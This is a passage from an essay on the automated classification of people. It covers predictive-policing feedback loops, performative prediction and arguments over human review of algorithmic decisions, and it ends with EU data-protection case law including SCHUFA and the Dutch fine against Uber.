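When both districts have a true rate of 10%, any split of checks between them reproduces itself, even 90 to 10. If the second district's true rate is instead 11%, the first district's share of recorded cases becomes 0.10s ÷ (0.10s + 0.11(1 − s)), where s is its share of checks. If the agency reallocates its checks each year by the latest records, the first district's share of checks falls from 60% to about 48% after five years. That is almost right, since the district has 10 of every 21 cases. But the share then keeps falling towards zero, because each check moved to the second district finds slightly more cases on average than it would have found in the first.

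*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing as an urn with red balls for one district and black balls for another. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to that district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The paper proves that when crime rates are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start, so the system never detects that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% in the first district and 11% in the second, the system ends up sending the officer to the second every time.

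Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with drug crime data from Oakland, California. They compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Estimates of drug use implied that the top district should get 56.7% of the patrols, but when the simulation used only crimes that officers discovered, it ended up with all the patrols. Crimes that residents report distort the results less, because people can call the police from anywhere. Giving these reports half the weight reduced the error but did not remove it.

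The remedy is to discard more records from the places police visit more. If officers spend 90% of their days in one district, the program discards 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. Applied to the table, this keeps 24 of the 60 cases and 24 of the 40, so the districts come out equal. Dividing cases by checks would also show that the districts are equal, as long as both still get some checks. With this correction, the Oakland simulations settled around the right split, as did simulations of PredPol, a commercial system then in use in Los Angeles.

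These results come from simulations, which assume that officers and residents record crime in proportion to its true rate. Ensign and colleagues consider this assumption generous and warn that the remedy might fail if it doesn't hold. An agency can also check some people at random, as DWP does with its control group for benefit advances, which gives it some cases that the model did not choose.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

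In the two districts, the system changes only what the agency sees, but a prediction can also change what happens. Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues set out a general theory of both effects in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Standard machine learning assumes that the data will be the same whichever model an institution uses. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) explains that the theory drops this assumption and allows the choice of model to change the people, the outcomes or both, in almost any way.

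Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once someone uses that model. The model's average error, called the performative risk, is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with each case z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the size of the error on case z, and E means the average. The settings determine both the predictions and the cases on which those predictions are tested. A model is performatively optimal if no other settings give a lower risk once their effects on the data are counted. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. But a stable model need not be optimal. Every split of the checks between two equal districts is stable in this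 sense, including the 60–40 split.

Some predictions lead people to act in ways that make them less accurate. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, since drivers who hear about a jam may take another road. Similarly, doctors who get a warning about a patient in intensive care try to prevent the predicted outcome. This causes problems when someone retrains the model on the resulting data. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls the distortion performative bias. Suppose a county gives rental assistance to the families whom a model ranks as most likely to become homeless, and the money keeps them housed. In the new data, those families look safe. If a developer retrained the model on that data without accounting for the assistance, it would rank those families lower, and they would lose the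 help that had kept them housed.

A prediction about people can affect them only if someone sees it or acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in claiming that all predictions about people are performative, meaning that they change what they predict. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions affect them. This contradicts the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who concluded that published economic forecasts must be invalid because people react to them. But the accurate predictions are often undesirable, so an agency can't defend a forecast merely by showing that it came true.

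### Groups that nobody knows they belong to

Suppose a fraud model gives high scores to people who apply after midnight, from an address shared by people with different surnames, with a bank account less than a month old. A student, a night-shift worker and a woman who has just left a violent partner could all match. The agency would then treat them as members of a group that has no name and that they have never heard of.

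*Classification, Slippage, Failure and Discovery* (2021) argues that classification systems have to acknowledge their dependence on the people who construct the categories. That dependence holds for the labels "fraud" and "not fraud", which somebody chose, but not for the group of midnight applicants, which the program formed because their combination of traits went with fraud in old cases. Reading the code would not reveal this group. Jarke, Prietl and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Regimes*, point out that researchers who want to understand such a system have to study its training data and the people who train and use it.

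Rouvroy and Berns (2009) argue in *Le corps statistique* that data mining makes collective challenge "unthinkable", even if its effects are discriminatory, because it sorts people into many shifting categories that match no group with a shared social experience, such as an ethnicity or a religion. Hacking's account of resistance helps to explain why. The leading example in *Making Up People*, his 2006 essay in the London Review of Books, is gay people, who took back control of a category that doctors had made into an illness. They knew what the category was and that they were in it, and they could find one another. The midnight applicants have none of these advantages, and the next round of training may break up their group before anyone discovers it.

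"Unthinkable" is too strong, though. Parents whose child benefit HMRC had stopped could see that their money was missing, and recognise their own case in a news report, without knowing the matching rule. A shared injury can bring people together even when the category does not, but this is much harder if the injury is a slightly higher price or a job advertisement that never appeared. *Status work in the data society*, an essay from the Berlin research institute HIIG, questions for a related reason whether scores are producing new social classes, since the data only partly address collectives as such. People can share a position in Fourcade and Healy's sense without feeling that they have anything in common.

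Discrimination law does little for such groups because it generally prohibits discrimination only on listed grounds. The American Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, age, marital status or receipt of public assistance, among other things. Applying after midnight is not a listed ground in any such law. The woman in the example could argue that the rule, though neutral on its face, falls more heavily on women. But she would need to know the rule or have figures on whom it flags, and the agency holds both.

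In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that European and North American law should protect groups created by automated classification that do not overlap with any protected group, and currently does not. One traditional reason for protecting a characteristic is that people can't change it. Someone can apply at noon instead of midnight, but only if they know that the time affects the decision. Wachter therefore treats hidden criteria as immutable in practice.

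One objection to Wachter's argument is that every rule creates groups, and a law that protected all of them would make it impossible to select anyone for anything. Lenders, for example, have good reason to treat people who miss payments differently. The argument is more convincing for people who apply at midnight than for late payers, who know they paid late and can usually guess that it matters.

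### What clerks did already

Most of these effects can occur without computers. Apartheid officials used a single racial category to govern a person's whole life, and credit reporting companies ranked borrowers on standard scales in the nineteenth century. A police commander who uses a paper map to send patrols wherever last year's arrests were will create a runaway feedback loop, because more patrols lead to more arrests, which then draw more patrols.

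The clearest novelty of automated classification is that it can sort people into groups that have no name. A clerk's prejudice, even an unadmitted one, is normally about a kind of person other people would recognise. *The Ordinal Society*, as quoted by Jotwell, an American site that reviews legal scholarship, argues that machine learning methods "identify new classes of people" as well as reproducing old ones such as race and sex.

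Software also makes errors more uniform. A bigoted loan officer affected the customers of one branch, who could try another bank. FICO, the largest American credit-scoring company, claims that lenders use its scores in 90% of their decisions, so a mistake in a borrower's file is hard to escape. But uniform errors are easier to study. Ensign and colleagues could correct for patrol patterns by discarding some of the program's explicit counts, which can't be done with a police officer's memories.

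### The case for scoring people

Before credit scoring, American loan officers met applicants in person and judged them partly on their looks, manner and conversation, and on local gossip. A score based on someone's own repayment record was meant to be fairer, and in the 1970s the US government endorsed scoring as a way to remove racial discrimination from lending. Fourcade and Healy, who are not enthusiasts for scoring, find ample evidence that the new techniques widened access to the financial system. Between 1989 and 2007, the share of American households with a bank account for everyday transactions rose from 85% to 92%, and among the poorest fifth from 56% to 75%.

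Scoring can't explain all of the improvement, since the government deregulated banking in the same period. A bank account also doesn't guarantee access to credit, and the share of people who had difficulty getting regular credit grew in nearly every social group. Payday lenders, who need customers with bank accounts, grew from 2,000 shops in 1996 to 23,600 in 2007. Prejudice didn't disappear from the results either. A 2007 Federal Reserve report that Fourcade and Healy cite found that minorities were more likely than white people to be without credit or to get worse treatment, after allowing for other differences. Still, a system that admits poor people on bad terms may be better for some of them than one that turns them away, and some black borrowers in focus groups defended payday lenders on those grounds.

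Even Rouvroy and Berns concede that profiling is less open to human prejudice, particularly against minorities, than judging people one by one. They only deny that this makes profiling objective, because somebody still decides what is worth predicting.

Classification can also find people who need help. Hacking objects to critics who treat bureaucratic power as always bad, and mentions the systems that identify schoolchildren with developmental problems and assign them to special services. A child whom no official classifies may get no help. In a more recent example, the people whom the Allegheny County eviction model ranked highest became homeless at about twelve times the base rate, so a county with little money could use the model to reach people at high risk of homelessness. This result doesn't show that assistance would have kept them housed.

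The gain in consistency mainly disadvantages people in trouble. In Fourcade and Healy's account, a credit file records missed payments as individual choices and leaves out the harsh circumstances behind them. The loan officer who listened to gossip could also have listened to an applicant explain that she fell behind while she was ill.

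## Why people want a human in the decision

People who want a human in an automated decision hope for good sense and some sympathy. A loan officer who hears that an applicant fell behind while she was ill, for example, can disregard the missed payments. The officer can also disbelieve the applicant or dislike her. Those who want a human involved often disagree, sometimes without noticing, about where in the process that person should be and what they should do.

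### Where the human can be

In one arrangement, a human makes the decision with advice from a machine. A judge setting bail, for example, may read a risk score along with the rest of the file. In another, the machine recommends a decision and an official approves or rejects it. A supervisor can also watch a system that acts on its own and step in when something looks wrong. After a decision takes effect, a tribunal or a senior official can hear an appeal. People also set the rules before any decisions are made, including what the model predicts and what happens to those it flags.

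At the Department for Work and Pensions, a model flags requests for an advance, and the employee who reviews a flagged request decides the case rather than approving the model's output. HM Revenue and Customs' review of child benefit cases was more like an appeal, because it came after the payments had stopped.

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* borrows three labels from the debate about military drones. A human is "in the loop" if the machine acts only on a human command, "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself but a human can override it, and "out of the loop" if there is no human oversight. The labels leave out the people who hear appeals and set the rules. In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision. They use this definition because most regulators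 think that way, but they consider it misleading because people affect these systems in many other ways.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues that practically every machine decision already involves human judgement, because people choose the model's training data and its target. If that judgement were enough, a right to a human decision would give people nothing new. Huq therefore takes the right to mean human judgement after the model has classified the person. Anyone who defends the right has to explain why it matters that the judgement comes after classification.

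### What the human is for

According to Crootof and colleagues, policymakers who require a human in the decision rarely say why, and without a stated purpose nobody can tell whether adding the human worked. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the human, and one person may fill several. Some of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy, and a regulator might want them filled even if that meant more mistakes.

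To separate these roles, suppose the classifier never errs. The imaginary benefits agency's model would then flag the 2,000 claimants whom the agency pays wrongly and none of the other 98,000, so the agency would no longer have to trade one kind of error for another. The last column of the table shows what would be left for a human to do.

| Role | What the human does | If the classifier never errs |
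|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches mistakes, allows for circumstances, counteracts bias | Catching mistakes disappears, and the rest partly remains |
| Resilience | Takes over when the system fails | Remains only if the system can still break down |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons | Remains |
| Dignitary | Protects the dignity of the person affected | Remains |
| Accountability | Bears liability or blame | Remains for the choice of rule and penalty |
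| Stand-in | Serves as proof that somebody has done something about automation | Remains as a symbol |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Remains |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | Remains |
| Interface | Links the system to its users | Remains |

Even a perfectly accurate model would leave a need for human correction, partly because a true finding doesn't settle what to do. A model may correctly find that an agency overpaid a woman, but someone still has to decide whether to demand the money in the week she left a violent partner. A perfectly accurate classifier can also be biased. If an agency publishes a complicated form only in English, people who read English badly will make more mistakes on it, and the classifier will correctly flag them more often than others.

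An easily overlooked benefit of human review is that it slows decisions down. Even an agency with a perfect classifier could overwhelm local advice centres by sending 2,000 demands for repayment on the same morning. Crootof and colleagues mention that regulators could similarly curb high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade.

A person can reasonably bear liability for a final decision only if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call someone who lacks these a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for an outcome they could not have changed. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns of scapegoating, because human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the person in the loop to people outside it.

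Giving reasons is supposed to make decisions more legitimate, and some evidence suggests that people see decisions as more legitimate when humans are involved. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. But the source of the data mattered far more to them than who or what made the decision. A human can also make a decision look legitimate by giving a reason that had nothing to do with it.

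### The argument from individual justice

Some defenders of human judgement believe that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can serve it. The claim that machines cannot serve it is fairly secure for the systems most agencies use, because a statistical model generalises from old cases and a hand-written rule is a generalisation somebody made in advance. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly contrasts the population-level knowledge behind predictive algorithms with the law's careful evaluation of an individual.

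One objection is that officials generalise too. An investigator who is suspicious of applications made after midnight has learned that suspicion from earlier applications. Huq adds that an agency can give a machine evidence about the individual, and an official can rely on statistics.

Binns's argument can still hold if officials can stop generalising when they need to. If the midnight applicant explains in a letter that she had just left home, an investigator can accept this as a reason even though nobody had listed it in advance. A conventional fraud model can't take it into account unless a developer has already provided an input for it. But a language model can read her letter and respond to its contents, so the ability to consider an unexpected reason no longer separates people from all machines.

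Another of Huq's objections depends on how the law is written. Most excuses are irrelevant under a speed limit of 50 miles per hour but can matter under an instruction to drive reasonably. If benefit law lists all the facts that count, an official who considers anything else departs from the law. Individual justice therefore requires some discretion. Agencies often have discretion over how quickly to recover money or whether to add a penalty, even if the law fixes who is eligible.

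The argument is strongest on evidence about what someone has done. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of those odds. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen turned out to be another colour, the owner would merely have been unlucky, but the friend's mistake would suggest a problem with her eyesight. This is because her belief depends on the screen's actual colour, while the owner's depends only on the odds.

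A fraud score is more like the owner's belief. It is based on the fact that many applications with these features are fraudulent, and it would be the same if this particular applicant were honest. Huq accepts that penalties based on such evidence don't deter people, because honesty would not have saved them. He then argues that only the state has an interest in deterrence, so the individual has no complaint. But a claimant who loses money because of what similar people did seems to have a grievance of her own, whether or not the penalty deters anyone. Huq also argues that most public uses of machine learning make predictions, and that statistics are a proper basis for those. Fraud flags are an exception, because they concern something the person has already done.

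If the classifier never errs, and would not have erred had the facts been different, its output is as good as the friend's testimony, and the complaint about evidence disappears. But suppose the agency has overpaid two people by the same amount, one who hid a job and one who misread a form while in hospital. A classifier of wrong payments correctly flags both payments and treats the two people identically. Developers could train it to recognise blame as well, but somebody would have to decide what counts as blameworthy, including in situations nobody has yet imagined.

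Some lawyers hope that automation will make the state more attentive to differences like these. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, has discussed this possibility in a speech, along with savings in time and labour. Endicott and Yeung (2021) see benefits in using data to fit the law to each person, but they argue that doing so without restraint is incompatible with the rule of law, because individuals need room to act for themselves and the state must exercise its own agency. On this view, a government that let software work out what each citizen owed would have given up part of its job, even if citizens liked the results.

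### The argument from dignity

The first premise of the dignity argument is that institutions should treat people as persons and never as mere objects. The second is that a fully automated decision about something important treats a person as an object, because the machine processes only what the legal scholar Lee Bygrave calls a "data shadow". If both premises are true, the institution owes the person some human attention.

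Crootof and colleagues separate a strong form of this argument from a weak one. In the strong form, the presence of a human in itself makes the decision more humane. In the weak form, the human matters because of something the human does, such as considering the person's circumstances or letting the person challenge the decision. The weak form holds only if the human does these things, and under it a machine could take on the role if it were able to do them.

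Huq objects that human decision-makers can seriously harm dignity. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her for a bad reason. A machine does not judge her character. Huq points to Woebot, a therapy chatbot that some users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and suggests that welfare recipients, whom other people often stigmatise, might feel the same way. He also argues that "dignity" is too vague to settle anything by itself. A 2011 survey found that US Supreme Court justices had used the word in five different senses.

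One of Huq's own examples shows that a human decision-maker does not guarantee dignity. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances, because this would treat the people on board as objects. The court objected to that treatment even though a human official would have given the order.

Defenders of the strong form can reply that Huq is mostly describing how a decision feels. A claimant may prefer a polite website to a rude clerk and still be entitled to have her case considered by someone who understands what it means to lose the rent money. The clerk, unlike a program, could lose a job and end up claiming the same benefit. Claimants who find the website less humiliating could waive their right to a human. This reply has some force, but it assumes that the clerk reads the file, and Crootof and colleagues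 warn that humans may rubber-stamp decisions.

The strong form of the argument applies even if the classifier is perfect. The 2,000 claimants would get correct letters, but no human would have looked at their cases. It is hard to believe that this wrongs someone the agency has overpaid by £40, but easier if the letter takes away a family's home. The argument therefore seems to support human attention much more strongly in the gravest cases than in the routine decisions that make up most of an agency's work.

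### The argument from legitimacy

Danaher is concerned with decisions that the state can enforce. A procedure for making them is legitimate if it gives the state rightful authority over the people affected. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in decisions and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for either.
3. Growing reliance on these systems is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

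Danaher adapts his concern about opacity from the philosopher David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that better outcomes don't entitle experts to rule if they can't justify their decisions in terms everybody else can follow. Danaher thinks the same of software. He distinguishes this concern from the more familiar privacy concern that organisations collect data secretly.

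Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses to illustrate how opacity might creep in. Software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so very different products sit side by side. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything unless the software plots a route for them. Danaher fears that public administration could gradually reach the same condition as officials adopt one useful system after another.

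Danaher argues that citizens need to know more than a system's purpose. If software looks for likely tax evaders, treating taxpayers as equals means letting them examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every line of code. He admits that engineers could in principle build systems that people understand, but he expects this to be difficult because companies and governments protect their secrets, machine learning produces rules that are hard to interpret, and new software is usually built on older software. These are good reasons to expect opacity, but secrecy is a political choice, and an agency can often use a simpler model.

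Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, disputes the link between opacity and legitimacy. Volkov argues that opacity makes human government illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and related obligations. A governing algorithm would not seem to be subject to those constraints in the same way, so opacity alone can't show that its rule is illegitimate. This objection is serious if an algorithm really is the ruler. It matters less at a benefits office, where the government still rules and still has duties to the people it pays, because Danaher's argument can rest on those duties.

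Huq would object to the first premise, since states do many things without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court declines to hear most appeals without explaining why, and legislatures pass statutes that change people's lives without having to justify every clause. But citizens can read a statute and vote against the legislators who passed it, while a secret fraud model offers them neither option.

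*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with political philosophy. Danaher does engage with it. He thinks that legitimacy depends on procedures as well as results, so a classifier that never erred would still threaten legitimacy if nobody could understand it. Someone who thinks that procedures are legitimate only because of their results would have no objection left to such a classifier. Danaher accepts that its benefits might outweigh the threat.

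The argument supports some kinds of human involvement more than others. When an official approves recommendations in a back office, the claimant takes no part in the decision. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) observes that writing about human oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system and neglects whether the person affected can understand and question it. Danaher's premises better support appeals and a public say in the rules. He considers human review of algorithms as a remedy, but doubts that it would be enough by itself.

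### Huq's alternative

Huq concludes that none of these arguments justifies a general right to a human decision. For the opposing view, he uses data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Most people would conclude that everybody in Taylor's position should be able to reach such a person.

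Huq imagines a group of "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the machine has rightly refused but who appeal anyway. An official has no easy and reliable way to tell them from the Catherines, who were wrongly refused. Appeals may also favour people with money or education over people who were wrongly refused. If an official approves an Elizabeth, somebody who needs the assistance may not get it. Huq therefore thinks a system should be judged by the total number of errors it makes, which he expects human review to increase in many settings.

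This depends heavily on how good the machine is. Let W be the number of wrong flags and R the number of right ones. If a reviewer clears a share a of the wrong flags and a share b of the right ones, review reduces the number of errors when

W × a > R × b

Suppose a reviewer clears 60% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones. At the imaginary agency, where 4,000 of the 5,000 flags are wrong, this reviewer corrects 2,400 errors and makes 100. If the model improved until it flagged only 2,000 people, 250 of them wrongly, the same reviewer would correct 150 errors and make 175. And if the classifier never erred, every override would be a mistake. Huq's argument is therefore strong for very accurate systems and weak for fraud models like the agency's, at least if the reviewer is any good. (The formula also counts every error equally, which few claimants would.)

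Huq cites the American sentencing guidelines, a simple algorithm worked out on paper. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from them in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and some studies found larger racial disparities. This shows that discretion can make similar cases come out differently. It is less clear that discretion led to more errors, because there is no agreed standard for the right length of a sentence.

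Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. It should also comply with the law on due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. The proposal directs effort towards testing the whole system. Huq thinks reviewing cases one at a time might even delay a repair by making a bad system tolerable.

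Taylor could fairly reply that a better model next year would not have housed her. Huq answers that an error alone does not prove that someone was wronged. He points out that criminal courts accept that some convictions will be mistaken, but those courts also hear appeals. Human review and systematic testing can also work together, since a run of successful appeals can show that a model is faulty. Huq allows that individual reviews may have this use.

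Huq also limits his own argument, saying that machines should not decide where there is too little historical data, where no measurable outcome corresponds to what the decision is about, or where the question is partly ethical. The last limit leaves a great deal to humans. But Huq based it on the technology of 2020, and today's language models can discuss at length what would be fair to a claimant. Anyone who still wants to keep ethical questions for people needs a reason other than the machine's inability to address them. The arguments from dignity and legitimacy are attempts to give such a reason.

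### An official who signs recommendations

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who helped design or use it, who understands what it can do, and who recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for those actions.

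Suppose a housing official receives 120 recommendations a day and signs each after about three minutes. One recommendation is to refuse a man who missed two appointments while he was in hospital. The letter that proves he was there is in another department's files. The software is correct that he missed both appointments, so a classifier that made no errors about attendance would still recommend refusing him.

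If illness is a good reason to miss an appointment, the arrangement fails the tracking condition, because the outcome would be the same whether or not he was ill. The official could take his illness into account, but only if she had access to the letter and the authority to act on it. The office could also meet the condition without her by connecting the software to the hospital's records.

Tracing is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the people involved may understand the whole system only collectively. The official who signs the decision can be identified and knows that she will get the blame, but she does not know how the software reaches its advice. The developer knows how the software works but does not know that the official has three minutes per case. The manager who set that pace has never seen the software's error rates.

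Discussing AI systems that write code, Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that someone who only has to approve or reject an output can do so without understanding it. A quick approval can still be a considered one if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. Lumbroso proposes recording, with every consequential choice, what would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. In the housing case, the recommendation might read "refuse, unless he had a medical reason for missing both appointments". The official would then know to check for a medical reason, and an auditor could check whether she had done so.

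With fewer cases, better records and real authority, the official could meet the standard. But the test does not require anyone to approve each decision. A manager who understood the software, chose its rules and answered for the results could satisfy the tracing condition on their own.

The test is less helpful when people's reasons conflict. If a minister wants as many refusals as the law permits, and the manager knowingly sets up the software to produce them, the office arguably has its system under control. The man who was in hospital still has a complaint against the people who control the system.

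## What the law counts as a human decision

Under European data protection law, the rules that protect the man who was in hospital could depend on whether the housing official's three minutes and signature amount to a real decision. If they do, the law treats the refusal as hers, made with the help of software. Otherwise, it treats the refusal as the machine's decision, forbids it unless an exception applies, and generally entitles him to an explanation and a way to contest the result. Lawmakers have relied on this distinction for nearly fifty years.

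### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France adopted an early version of the rule in January 1978, in its law on data processing, files and liberties. Under the law, no court could base a judgment about a person's conduct on automated processing that defined their profile or personality. Government offices and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Another article gave people the right to know and challenge the information and reasoning behind any automated result used against them.

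The European Union followed the milder rule. Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive covered decisions that significantly affected a person and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their work, creditworthiness or conduct. In 1992, the European Commission had said it feared that a machine's result would look so objective that a human decision-maker would give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The article did not address this concern, because it covered only decisions made without human involvement.

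### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Data Protection Directive in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing", including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects.

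The GDPR does not define "decision". In the Department for Work and Pensions' advances system, the score, the flag and the refusal could each be one. If only the refusal counts, Article 22 does not apply, because an employee makes it. If the flag counts, the system has made an automated decision before the employee is involved.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators revised in 2018, token human involvement doesn't stop a decision from being "solely" automated. The regulators warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement" and require meaningful oversight. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automated profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The housing official may well fail this test, since she can't see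 the letter from the hospital.

An investigator can't easily tell from the results alone whether a review is meaningful. At the imaginary benefits agency, 4,000 of the 5,000 flags are wrong, so a reviewer who upheld them all would not be checking them. But if the classifier never erred, a careful reviewer would also uphold every flag. A high agreement rate is therefore evidence of rubber-stamping only if the investigator knows how often the classifier is wrong. The investigator also needs to know how long reviewers spend on each case, which records they open, and what happens to them if they disagree with the classifier.

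The effect on the person must also be serious. The regulators' guidelines give the denial of child or housing benefit as an example of a legal effect, and the refusal of a job as a similarly significant one. According to the guidelines, most targeted advertising does not qualify, although it may if it exploits people's vulnerabilities. A one-day wait for an advance is harder to classify, because it would be trivial to most people but less so to someone with no money for food.

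An organisation may take a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. For decisions that rest on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

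Public agencies will usually need the exception for decisions that a law authorises. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list minimum safeguards for this exception, so a bank's customer has a more specific guarantee than a benefit claimant. France used the exception in 2018 to let agencies automate more of their decisions. Its Constitutional Council accepted the change on the condition that no agency relies solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. Agencies must therefore control the rules, but nobody has to review each case.

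### When a score is a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a bad score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but withheld the weight it gave to each factor, which it called a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

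The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the score worked. SCHUFA, which did know, could say it had merely helped to prepare the decision. The ruling closes this gap by treating the production of the score as the automated decision, even if a bank clerk later signs the refusal.

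The Court did not say how often a recipient must follow a score before the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A lender that refuses 99% of low scorers presumably does, but one that refuses 60% might be giving real weight to other facts. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one organisation both produces the score and makes the final decision. In that case there is no gap between lender and credit agency, because the same organisation holds all the information. But the Court also reasoned that a score can determine the outcome before anyone looks at the file, and that reasoning still applies.

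That uncertainty matters for fraud flags because, if officials refused nearly everyone a model flagged, a claimant could argue from SCHUFA that the flag was the decision. The argument is largely untested against public agencies, and the Dutch court that struck down the welfare fraud system SyRI in 2020 relied on other grounds. British courts may consider SCHUFA but do not have to follow it, because it was decided after the United Kingdom left the EU's legal system.

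The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to the person's data. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her creditworthiness as too low.

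Handing over the formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that an organisation could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet might say, for instance, that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. This resembles Lumbroso's proposal to record what would have reversed a decision. An organisation that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

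These explanations would help people contest their classification, but the GDPR guarantees them only for automated decisions that Article 22 covers. To get one, someone refused by a human who had seen their score has to show that the score effectively determined the decision, and they may need the explanation to show that.

### Uber's drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for leaving decisions about suspending drivers to software. The European Data Protection Board published the authority's summary as *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and that the deactivation became permanent if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were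 blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch regulator handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The regulator says Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has issued a final ruling.

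Uber calls the fine disproportionate. The company says its policies include human reviews and opportunities to dispute a suspension, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It describes the suspensions for suspected fraud as usually brief and denies ever automating a permanent deactivation. It also says that few drivers were affected and that low ratings led to 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021.

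Parts of Uber's answer could be true without helping its case. A review that a driver can request after a suspension is a safeguard, but it does not make the suspension a human decision. The figure of 126 covers only one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber and the regulator also disagree about whether a person or an automated system permanently deactivated drivers' accounts, and the appeal may have to settle that.

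The fine offers little guidance on how much human involvement is enough. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection regulator, which cooperated in the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". In an earlier dispute that was closer to the borderline, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers it accused of fraud.

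### Britain permits more and asks less

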